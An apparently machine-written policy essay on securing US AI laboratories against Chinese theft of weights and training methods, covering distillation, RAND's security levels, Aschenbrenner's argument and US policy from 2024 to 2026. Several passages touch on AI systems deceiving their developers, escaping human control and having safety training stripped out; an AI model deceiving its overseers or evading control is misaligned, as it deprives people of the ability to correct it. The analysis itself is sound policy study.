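# Preserving the US lead over China as a reason to secure AI laboratories

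## What AI laboratories hold that a rival could steal

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about the theft of AI models. He asked each company for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile parties to get at its model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), and for an account of how it defends them. Reuters reported that Khanna feared a hostile non-state group could use an advanced model's weights to endanger all of humanity, and that China could steal such weights and wipe out the American lead in AI with one click.

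Khanna put both fears into a single sentence, but they call for protecting different things. To prevent a catastrophe, a company need only secure the models that could cause one, but to preserve the US lead it should secure anything that would help a Chinese competitor, including models that couldn't hurt anybody. The argument from the lead has support in both parties. In April 2026 the office of Senator Banks, an Indiana Republican, published a letter in which senators told AI companies that weights are an especially valuable target for the Chinese Communist Party (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

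Whether one theft could erase the US lead over China depends on what the US leads in and on what the thief takes, because AI companies hold several different things.

### Weights, secrets, data and chip designs

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are private firms, and are poorly suited to guarding a strategic technology. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) described them as relatively new companies with little experience of serious espionage, whose business often consists of giving as many people as possible access to what a spy would want.

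In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) listed what AI laboratories hold as finished models and the algorithms, data and hardware that go into them. Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

A finished model consists of its weights, a huge collection of numbers that training adjusts over months, on thousands of chips, until the model's answers are good. Toner estimated that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes, about what an ordinary external hard drive holds. Getting that much data out of a company unnoticed is hard but possible. A thief who manages it has the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training, and can modify the model or build on it freely.

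A thief who has a model's weights still needs two things to use them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, the American research organisation. He needs computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which he may be able to work out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), against a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. At that rate, the training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both prices are old now, but the gap between them explains why specialists broadly rank weights as the first thing to protect. Running a model at scale is still expensive, because serving a hundred million customers, or keeping many thousands of copies at work, takes data centres full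 of chips, which the thief would have to obtain separately.

Whoever steals a model also controls how it is used. Customers normally use a model through the company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse and cut them off. In a study of models with public weights, the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out that developers have much less chance to monitor a model once people run it on their own machines. The same would be true of a stolen model. A thief can also remove the safety training, which makes the model refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, warned in a talk on guarding data centres and weights.

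Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for designing and training models. Toner's examples are a model's architecture, the "recipe" or sequence of training steps, small pieces of practical know-how, and ideas that nobody has tried yet. A secret may be only a sentence or a few long, and a spy could copy it from an internal document or a chat channel. Often no break-in is needed, because researchers take what they know from one employer to the next.

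Secret methods are harder to guard than model weights. The weights sit in one enormous file, so a security team can watch for a sudden outflow of terabytes. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found methods scattered across source code, documentation, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. They noted that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on.

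A rival that steals a better method of making models still needs chips, training data and a team that can apply the method to produce a model. For a Chinese laboratory that already has some of each, a good method could save months of failed experiments or make a limited stock of chips go further, and it could keep doing so for every model the laboratory trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accordingly count the erosion of technological leads among the harms of disclosure. Thiergart mentioned the less discussed harm that a rival who knows how a company trains its models is better placed to sabotage them.

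A laboratory's training data includes trillions of words of text, much of it from the internet, as well as carefully written examples of tasks the company cares about, rankings in which people or models compare answers, and text that other models produced. RAND observed that laboratories often scrape such data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they don't have exclusive control over it. The scraped text is the least secret part, because a rival can scrape it too. The expensive human-made material is a more tempting target, and some of it is held by outside suppliers. Hackers took four terabytes of data from one of these suppliers, Mercor, in spring 2026. Stealing a training set would save a rival the work of collecting it, but the rival would still need its own methods and chips to train a model.

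The last item on Toner's list is hardware, where the most sensitive secrets are chip designs. They are also the hardest to exploit, because a design is of limited use to a thief without access to a leading-edge factory, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs the overwhelming majority of those. Lohn made a similar point about the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto chips. Building one is difficult even from stolen plans, and keeping it running takes decades of experience held in the minds of teams of engineers. But he cautioned that as companies reorganise their work around AI systems, they record more of what their staff know in computer-readable form, which hackers can copy. The gap between having the plans and being able to use them may therefore narrow.

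### Distillation

Most of the public dispute with China has instead been about distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers described the technique in 2015 as a way to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one, and it is legitimate in itself. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger Gemini models. Today the word often refers to the simpler practice of asking a strong model many questions and training a different model on its answers.

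A Chinese company can distill an American model without breaking into anything. It needs accounts and a way of hiding who is behind them, and all three leading American laboratories say that Chinese firms have done this to their models. Whether that counts as theft is unclear. The laboratories treat it as a breach of their terms of service, and Lohn told the commission that nobody can be certain whether American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbids it.

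Distillation can't copy a model whole, however, because the customer sees only its answers, and the weights that produced them never leave the company's servers. To use those answers, the customer must train another model on them, which requires chips, engineers and the rest of a training operation. The result is a different set of weights that imitates the original model on the sort of question the customer asked. Toner says distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of the work.

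People dispute how much that is worth. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was the sole or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up, though she said the public evidence doesn't settle how large its role is.

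Withholding a model protects it from distillation, because a rival can't distil a model it can't query, but it also makes the model's weights more attractive to steal. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, from general release. Lohn remarked that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, it would have to steal it.

### The five security levels

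Discussions of how well a laboratory guards all this usually borrow a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. It defines each level by the attacker whom a system can probably stop:

- **SL1** stops amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random in the hope of finding an open door.
- **SL2** stops most professional hackers who are looking for an opportunity and put only moderate effort into any one target.
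- **SL3** stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred times a year.
- **SL5** stops the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 as security that could "plausibly" thwart attackers who have a state's resources and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some still well below. Her informal estimate is more than a year old, but it gives an idea of how far laboratories are from SL4 and SL5, the levels that would cover an effort by China's intelligence services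 to obtain a leading model.

RAND developed a five-level scale for how securely a laboratory protects its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since developed a parallel five-level scale for algorithmic secrets. A laboratory could rate high on one scale and low on the other.

### What the lead is a lead in

When American officials speak of the lead over China, they usually mean how many months ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese ones do today. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from late 2026, puts the lead at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Lohn's figure is about half a year. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy in the Trump White House, has spoken of six to nine months.

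Months are an imprecise measure of a lead in AI, because a six-month gap represents a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. The comparison also covers only the models that outsiders can test, so it understates the lead of a laboratory that keeps its best work in-house.

Other measures of the US lead differ greatly from the half-year estimate. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, given to the House select committee on China, Alperovitch (2026) expected the industrial and military advantage to go to whoever runs the best models on the best infrastructure. Lohn reported that Chinese companies have already taken the lead among open models, whose developers publish the weights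 for anyone to download.

That last fact fits what some observers think China wants. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told the same House committee that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology they can put to use, rather than artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human experts across most fields. Lohn likewise described two races, in which American companies pursue the most capable system at almost any price and Chinese companies pursue the widest reach with models that are good enough. He concluded that China's incentives to steal are mixed, though growing.

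Stealing a model's weights would affect each of these leads differently. The thief would catch up in model quality, at least until the next American model came out, but the gap in computing power would not change. The thief might gain a good deal of revenue by selling the same abilities without having paid to develop them, but only as far as it had the chips to serve customers. For military use, the stolen model would supply half of what Alperovitch asks for.

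People who accept all of this still disagree about what the laboratories should do. Some argue that a theft of weights or algorithmic secrets would erase the American lead, so laboratories should protect now whatever a rival would gain from, dangerous or not. Others argue that security should tighten as a model becomes able to do more harm, and several laboratories have written this approach into voluntary policies. A third group argues that the lead depends mainly on things no thief can copy, such as chips, skilled people and how a country uses its models, so even a successful theft would reduce the lead less than Khanna fears.

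## The case that theft would erase the American lead

The best-known argument that theft could erase the American lead comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, might well arrive before the end of the decade. One essay, "Lock Down the Labs", is about security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that he had already written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information.

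### The argument step by step

Aschenbrenner mixes his argument with anecdotes and warnings. Taken apart, it runs like this:

1. Superintelligence will decide which countries hold military and economic power.
2. The United States is ahead of China in the race to build it.
3. The American advantage lies largely in model weights and algorithmic secrets, which a thief can copy.
4. China will make stealing them a top priority once its leaders understand what they are worth.
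5. The laboratories' present security would not stop a serious Chinese effort.
6. So whatever America spends on chips, data centres and research is wasted unless it also secures the laboratories, because China can take the result.

On the first premise, Aschenbrenner thinks that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper arguing against a race to superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2025) identify two conditions for this. AI would have to improve military power suddenly, since other states could develop their own systems and stay roughly level during a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear-armed country could no longer credibly threaten to strike back. Nobody has shown that either will happen. If AI instead spreads through economies gradually, as the technologies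 of the Industrial Revolution did, a theft that shortened the US lead by six months would hurt American companies but wouldn't determine which country dominates the other.

The second premise was partly a forecast. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default. They had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, so anybody with enough money and chips could build a decent model. Because the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing, he reasoned that they would accumulate discoveries China didn't have, unless those discoveries leaked. But most estimates now put the lead at around six months. This could be because secrets leaked, as he warned, but it is equally consistent with Chinese laboratories making the same discoveries themselves.

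The fourth premise, China's interest in stealing, is also a forecast. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped what artificial general intelligence would mean. Once it did, he expected it to commit billions of dollars, thousands of people and perhaps special forces to the effort. As examples of what intelligence agencies can already do, he cited getting into a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection and taking 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He found the timing somewhat reassuring, because the laboratories only had to keep ahead of China's effort as it grew. He thought private companies could probably cope with ordinary economic espionage but would need the government's help against the larger effort he expected later.

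Much of his evidence on current security is anecdotal. He describes researchers gossiping at San Francisco parties, secrets stored on commercial cloud services that are easy to hack, and offices where a passer-by can look in through the window. His firmest evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any laboratory. It admitted to being at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, where level 4 would give it some chance against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. That was more than two years ago, and laboratories have improved since, though Thiergart guessed in 2025 that most were still moving from SL2 to SL3.

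Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. A thief who copies American weights and secrets doesn't get American chips, so the money spent on chips isn't wasted in the way the money spent on a stolen model might be. Aschenbrenner answers that China may be able to build more than the United States, because it could much more easily power a 100-gigawatt data centre, and that it might also be less cautious. If so, matching American models through theft could be enough for China to win. But this depends on another prediction, about Chinese construction, and for now the United States is far ahead in computing power.

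### Why weights and secrets have different deadlines

Aschenbrenner granted that stealing the weights of GPT-4 would have done little for China without the recipe behind the model. He still wanted laboratories to start work on protecting weights, because keeping out China's intelligence services takes years. It requires new kinds of hardware and radically different data centres, which engineers need to build and test over several rounds. He thought artificial general intelligence might arrive in three or four years, more than two of which have now passed. A company that waited until it had a model worth stealing would therefore start years too late. It would have to either carry on and let China take the model, or stop until the security was ready and perhaps lose the lead.

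He argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately, years before weights did, because laboratories were already inventing the methods that would go into artificial general intelligence. They were running short of internet text to train on, a problem he called the data wall, and more chips wouldn't solve it. So they were trying other training methods, such as reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), having a model practise against itself, and training on text that models had written. He thought China would be unable to get past the data wall without these methods. He estimated that such secrets were worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, and he expected the key ones to leak within one to two years.

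Later events have weakened the claim that China is stuck. In January 2025, seven months after the essays appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Harris and Harris report that it matched o1, the best model OpenAI then offered its customers, on a wide range of important tests. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, used three fairly simple techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient. Harris and Harris are very worried about Chinese espionage, but they take V3 and R1 as a sign that China is making significant progress of its own. DeepSeek also published the techniques, so American laboratories could learn them too.

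Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4's weights were hardly worth stealing, so his argument gives a good reason to build strong security early but only a weak reason to treat every current model's weights as highly valuable. A secret training method, however, is useful to a rival today whether or not the model it produces could hurt anyone, so on his view a laboratory should guard it as soon as someone thinks of it.

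### The theft of an automated AI researcher

Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher, a model that can do AI research with little or no human help. Its owner could set many copies to work designing a better model, then have that model design the next one, and so on at increasing speed, a process usually called an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of an AI that works at 100 times the pace of a human researcher, with 10,000 copies running. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

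Aschenbrenner argues that if China stole the weights just before this process began, it could immediately start an intelligence explosion of its own, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. An ordinary stolen model goes out of date when the next American model comes out, but a stolen model that can do AI research could build its own successors. He also fears that companies will guard the data centres that run models less well than those that train them, although both will hold the same weights. The data centres that run models will probably be much larger, and there will be great pressure to use them for automated research.

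He says that the weights are all China would need to automate AI research. That can't be quite right, because China would also need many chips to run 10,000 copies of a model, and more for their experiments. Harris and Harris note that the United States could keep an overall lead after such a theft if it had far more chips for running models. The two countries would then start from the same model and improve it at different speeds. The United States would still be much worse off than if it alone had the model, but how much worse depends on how many chips China has by then.

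### A longer lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner also argues for keeping China out on safety grounds. He wrote that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right. With a lead of only one to two months, both countries would rush through the intelligence explosion without daring to stop and check whether their systems were under control. In his view, such a close race carries the greatest risk of self-destruction, even if the United States narrowly wins.

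He gave some examples of how a country could use a comfortable lead. It could spend an extra six months during the intelligence explosion making sure that its systems do what people intend. If AI made new weapons of mass destruction possible, the country could use its systems to look for defences. Officials would also have longer to think. Good security also helps more directly, because measures that keep spies out can help to contain a badly behaved AI, and because a thief could remove the developer's safeguards.

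So people who care mainly about AI accidents have a reason to care about the lead, as Harris and Harris also argue. They asked 12 current or former researchers at frontier laboratories how likely people were to lose control of a superintelligent AI once somebody built it. Most answers fell between 10% and 80%. Harris and Harris think a longer lead gives more time to develop ways of controlling such a system. They add that better intelligence about China's progress might give America the option of not building one at all, if it seemed unlikely that anyone could control it.

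This argument has two problems. The first is that today's lead of about half a year falls between Aschenbrenner's safe case and his dangerous one. Even perfect security starting tomorrow would only stop theft from shrinking the lead, which would still have to grow to reach the one or two years he wanted. The second is that a lead makes nobody safer unless whoever holds it uses the time for safety work. Many of the laboratory insiders whom Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that their managers would act on signs that a model was deceiving its developers, especially under pressure to release new capabilities. American companies also race against one another, and would continue to however far behind China was.

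Katzke and Futerman also argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence could overpower a superpower's armed forces should think that losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. In theory, the risk of losing control is highest during the same very rapid progress that would make superintelligence decisive. Aschenbrenner would agree with much of this, and it is partly why he wants a long lead. He disagrees with them about whether a country can race hard enough to get such a lead and then slow down once it has one.

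### Fermi's graphite

Aschenbrenner closes his case with a story from the Second World War. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard was urging American scientists to keep their work on nuclear fission secret from the Germans, but most of them disliked the idea. That autumn Enrico Fermi finished measurements showing that graphite might work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. When Szilard asked him not to publish, Fermi lost his temper and called the request absurd, but he gave way after further appeals.

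The Germans were then considering two moderators, graphite and heavy water. In early 1941 Walther Bothe wrongly concluded from measurements at Heidelberg that graphite would absorb too many neutrons. Because Fermi had kept his measurements secret, the Germans had no American figures that might have exposed the mistake. They chose heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says ultimately doomed their bomb project.

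He cites Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for Fermi's silence but gives no source for the German half of the story, on which the lesson depends. The historian Mark Walker gave a less dramatic account in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). According to Walker, the German army's ordnance office learned from another physicist's work that impurities could explain Bothe's result, but it stayed with heavy water because making graphite pure enough looked too expensive. Early in 1942 the office judged that nuclear weapons would not come in time to affect the war, and it never expanded the research to an industrial scale. If Walker is right, the Germans would have learned little from Fermi's figures, and a working graphite reactor might still not have led to a bomb.

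The analogy is also a poor fit for theft, because Fermi just didn't publish his numbers and nobody tried to steal them. The leading AI laboratories have already stopped publishing such results, which is far easier than keeping spies out. The story does illustrate, if one accepts Aschenbrenner's version, that a single small result can be worth a great deal to a rival who has gone wrong without knowing it. That is a fair reason to be careful with algorithmic secrets, including a laboratory's records of what didn't work.

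### The Gladstone report

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, published their report in April 2025 after a year studying how the US government could run a secure project to build superintelligence. They interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, laboratory researchers and former special forces soldiers, and toured a data centre with some of the soldiers to see how someone might attack it. The public copy has many redactions.

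Aschenbrenner warned that America would lose its lead if it didn't improve security soon, but Harris and Harris say that it has no lead until the laboratories are secure. China's intelligence services can spy on OpenAI, while American agencies can't lawfully do the same to an American company, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. A discovery in San Francisco could then reach the Chinese military before the American one.

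They also explain how a theft could leave the victim behind. When a rival steals a model's weights, the developer's lead in basic training immediately drops to zero. It may even turn negative, because the thief can combine the developer's discoveries with its own and hasn't spent its budget on training the stolen model. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former National Security Agency officers, thought the most likely outcome on the present course was a last-minute theft. In this scenario, when an American laboratory comes close to superintelligence, China takes what it needs to reproduce the work, quietly sabotages the laboratory, and hands the stolen technology to its own companies to finish.

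Sabotage matters much more in this account than in Aschenbrenner's. One of the former soldiers described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. Such an attack could also make it easier for China to steal a model, because a company that lost its most secure site in the middle of a race would have to stop work or move its model somewhere less secure. Harris and Harris conclude that a country in a race can't protect its weights without also protecting the buildings.

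Harris and Harris therefore argue that the government should first slow China's progress, including with covert operations, and secure American research against theft. It should speed up American research only after that, because without security, faster progress would help China at least as much as the United States. Aschenbrenner mostly wanted defences, but Harris and Harris don't believe that defences alone can work. Every experienced operator they spoke to agreed that the project would need to go on the offensive from the start.

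These claims are hard to assess because so many of them rest on anonymous sources. The most specific evidence comes from a former OpenAI researcher, who described two security flaws at the company. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said both went unfixed for months. This is one person's account of how weights could have been stolen, and it does not show that anyone stole them. The broader claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory is the judgement of Harris and Harris and of officials they interviewed.

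The report also advises the government to assume that China knows every algorithmic secret the American laboratories have and has passed them to its leading companies. This assumption makes sense for cautious planning, but taken as fact it creates a problem for the report's own argument. If Chinese companies have had all the secrets and are still behind, the secrets can't be the main thing keeping America ahead. The report includes a likely explanation from DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that American export controls on chips are the main limit on Chinese progress.

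The brothers are also less sure than Aschenbrenner that winning would be worth much. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the report, Edouard Harris said it was not clear that a superintelligence would give a country much of an advantage at present, because nobody knows how to control one. Jeremie Harris said that people who take the control problem seriously tend to dismiss the difficulty of striking a deal with China, and vice versa. He thinks both problems are real. The host, Nathan Labenz, saw their long list of vulnerabilities as a reason to try to rebuild trust with China instead of attempting a national project.

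### Models that companies have not released

Some versions of the case don't depend on superintelligence. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion essay that put China 7 to 10 months behind, is about models that laboratories are still testing or use only internally. These are a laboratory's most advanced systems, and China can't access them by opening an account.

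The writer expects China to use a stolen model in three ways. Its military and hackers could use it directly, for instance to find unknown flaws in software. Its researchers could use it to speed up their own AI development. And its companies could distil it into smaller, cheaper models and undercut American firms. DeepSeek had already shown that distillation can move reasoning skills from its large R1 model into small ones. The writer argues that Chinese companies could get round the export controls on chips by doing the same with a stolen American model.

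The last claim goes a little too far, since distillation also takes chips. Still, the commercial argument is useful because it holds even if AI never gets much better than it is now, and it applies to harmless models that would sell well. It is therefore a better reason to protect ordinary current models than anything in Aschenbrenner's essay, though the stakes are much lower. The proposed remedies are also milder. The government would share intelligence with the laboratories, publish voluntary security guidelines and name one agency to support the industry.

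In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, shares Aschenbrenner's fear that China could get advanced artificial general intelligence first, by its own efforts or by spying, and so win a monopoly on global power. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he would set security by how dangerous a model is. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. For intermediate-risk models, the state would enforce secrecy for the most sensitive assets, such as weights and new algorithms. Only high-risk models would get something close to military protection, with government audits of data centres and security clearances for staff.

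Arnold's test for danger includes a model's ability to plan strategically and act on its own, abilities that would also make the model valuable to China. The two rules would therefore often give the same result for the most powerful models, but different results for a clever training method that a laboratory had so far used only in a harmless model. Arnold takes most of his evidence about weak security from the Gladstone report, so his essay doesn't independently confirm it.

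### The same premise without the lockdown

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper accepts Aschenbrenner's first premise in full. It says that a country that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. But it argues that trying to keep China out of the laboratories would be a mistake.

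One practical reason is that closing every route to a superpower's spies could take years of extreme effort, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. By their account, at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing these people out would send their skills abroad, and a company would have to move everyone else to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that can stop well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to release a model on principle. They suggest modest measures: limiting access to the weights to people who need it, setting up programmes to watch for insider threats, and closing the blinds during internal presentations.

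They also rank the dangers differently. Theft by China concerns them, but they think publishing the weights of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse. Nobody can take back published weights, and terrorists are much more likely than a government to use them for a biological attack. They would rather the US compete with China in making chips and drones than try to be the only country with capable AI.

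Their deeper reason is that they don't believe China would let America have a decisive lead. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one superpower seemed close to a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. The rivals might begin by spying on it, then secretly spoil its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally fire missiles at it. Stealing the weights is one of the covert steps. Since each side knows the other can do all this, neither should expect to finish first.

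Spying is useful in such a standoff because each country needs to see what the other is doing to know whether it must act. A laboratory that China couldn't see into would look more threatening, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that extreme secrecy would raise the risk of escalation. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning supports this concern. They argue that a country can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. The first condition contradicts the argument for racing, and the second probably can't be met because a project of that size would be too hard to hide. The third would fail if security were good enough to shut China out, because China would then lose hope of winning.

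The deterrence theory's weak point is its assumption that each country can spot a dangerous project in time and would be willing to attack it. A vast new data centre is easy to see from space, but a stolen automated AI researcher would be harder to find because it could run on chips that had been serving ordinary customers the week before. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to help tell these uses apart, and suggest that AI systems might one day carry them out without revealing a company's secrets. Harris and Harris agree that on-chip monitoring might make a deal possible, but say that the technology is years away and that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China seriously today. They accept that trying to keep China out risks escalation, but argue that the present course does too, because no country can build what it describes as a superweapon without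 provoking its rivals.

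## How the argument entered US policy, 2024 to 2026

Officials in Washington quickly took up the language of a race with China, but they were much slower to act on the advice about guarding laboratories. In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which gives Congress non-binding advice, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence. It wanted the government to sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its top priority rating. Neither step would have protected laboratories from Chinese spies. The recommendation copied the original Manhattan Project's funding and urgency but not its security, which had included building whole towns behind fences.

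### Two rules on weights that did not last

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected the models' weights, both physically and against hackers. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

A week earlier, Biden's Commerce Department had issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mostly rationed exports of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those with unpublished weights and more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training. The department argued that, in the wrong hands, such models could help a foreign military, make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. But the rule set its threshold by the amount of training, which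 tends to make models both more valuable and more dangerous, so officials did not have to choose between restricting models for their value and restricting them for their danger.

Requiring an export licence is also a weak defence against theft, because it restrains the company that owns the weights but won't stop a spy from taking them. The rule set security standards for storing weights overseas, but those did not cover weights stored in the United States. In May 2025, before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement.

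### The AI Action Plan

The argument for securing AI laboratories to preserve the US lead came closest to official doctrine in July 2025, with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*. Its introduction describes a race for global dominance and the need for "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". The full text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a short section on protecting commercial and government AI innovations. The section's premise is that to keep American leadership, the government must deal with security risks to AI companies and their staff, intellectual property and systems.

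Nothing in that section depends on a model being dangerous, and the word "innovations" is broad enough to cover weights, training methods and data. That scope is about as wide as Aschenbrenner could have wanted. But the section's only recommendation is that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), should work with leading developers to help the companies protect themselves from hackers, insiders and other threats. The section sets no security standard, deadline or budget, and it places no duty on laboratories.

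In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the plan's emphasis on laboratory security and cited Aschenbrenner's warning about Chinese theft as the reason it mattered. Bullock added that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency actions that followed.

The plan sets far stricter security requirements for military and intelligence data centres. These must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly RAND's SL5. The Pentagon, CAISI and others are to write the technical standards with industry. The stated reason is that these centres will process some of the government's most sensitive data. The plan doesn't call for laboratories to adopt the same standards for their own weights, though they could.

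Another section encourages American companies to publish their models' weights because open models could become global standards in business and research, which would give them what the plan calls geostrategic value. This seems to conflict with secrecy if China's possession of American weights would erase the lead. But the two sections concern different kinds of lead, since secrecy protects an advantage in quality and open models help American technology spread. The plan lets each developer decide which matters more for a given model.

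The plan addresses the dangers of AI in a separate section, which directs CAISI to test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One reason it gives is that foreign adversaries will probably soon have models with capabilities similar to those of American ones. This part of the plan therefore assumes that rivals will catch up soon, whatever the laboratories do about security.

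The clearest public example since then of CAISI working with a laboratory is of this second kind. In June 2026 it reviewed the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Such safeguards limit what a customer can get a model to do, but even strong ones do not stop somebody from copying the weights. Intelligence agencies may be doing more in private, since a warning to a company about a particular spy would rarely become public.

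### The defence acts

Some members of Congress wanted the government to give laboratories more detailed advice. In June 2025 Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act with the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House select committee on China. The bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write an "AI Security Playbook" covering vulnerabilities, ways of detecting threats, cyber and physical defences, and contingency plans. LaHood argued for it almost entirely by appealing to the US lead over China. In Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*, he said that America was ahead of China, "but not by much", and that the winner would gain in warfare and economic influence. The playbook would be advisory and would apply only to "highly sensitive" AI systems.

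Congress usually puts measures like this in the defence authorization act, because it passes one every year. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that the act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. The most relevant provision, Section 1513, directs the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires and to include those standards in its contracts. The section covers weights, source code, training data and the methods behind a model, so it is one of the few American laws to address algorithmic secrets.

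Its stated purpose is to reduce the Pentagon's risks from using AI. An enemy that stole or tampered with a model the armed forces rely on could learn its weaknesses or make it fail. The standards apply through contracts, so they might not cover a company's most valuable research model if the Pentagon never buys it. Even so, this may be the most practical measure in any of these documents, because companies want Pentagon business, and a laboratory that secures its systems for one big customer may find it easier to secure the rest in the same way.

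According to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025), the act also requires tiered cybersecurity and access controls for biological data that comes from Pentagon-funded research and that developers could use to train AI. But negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China.

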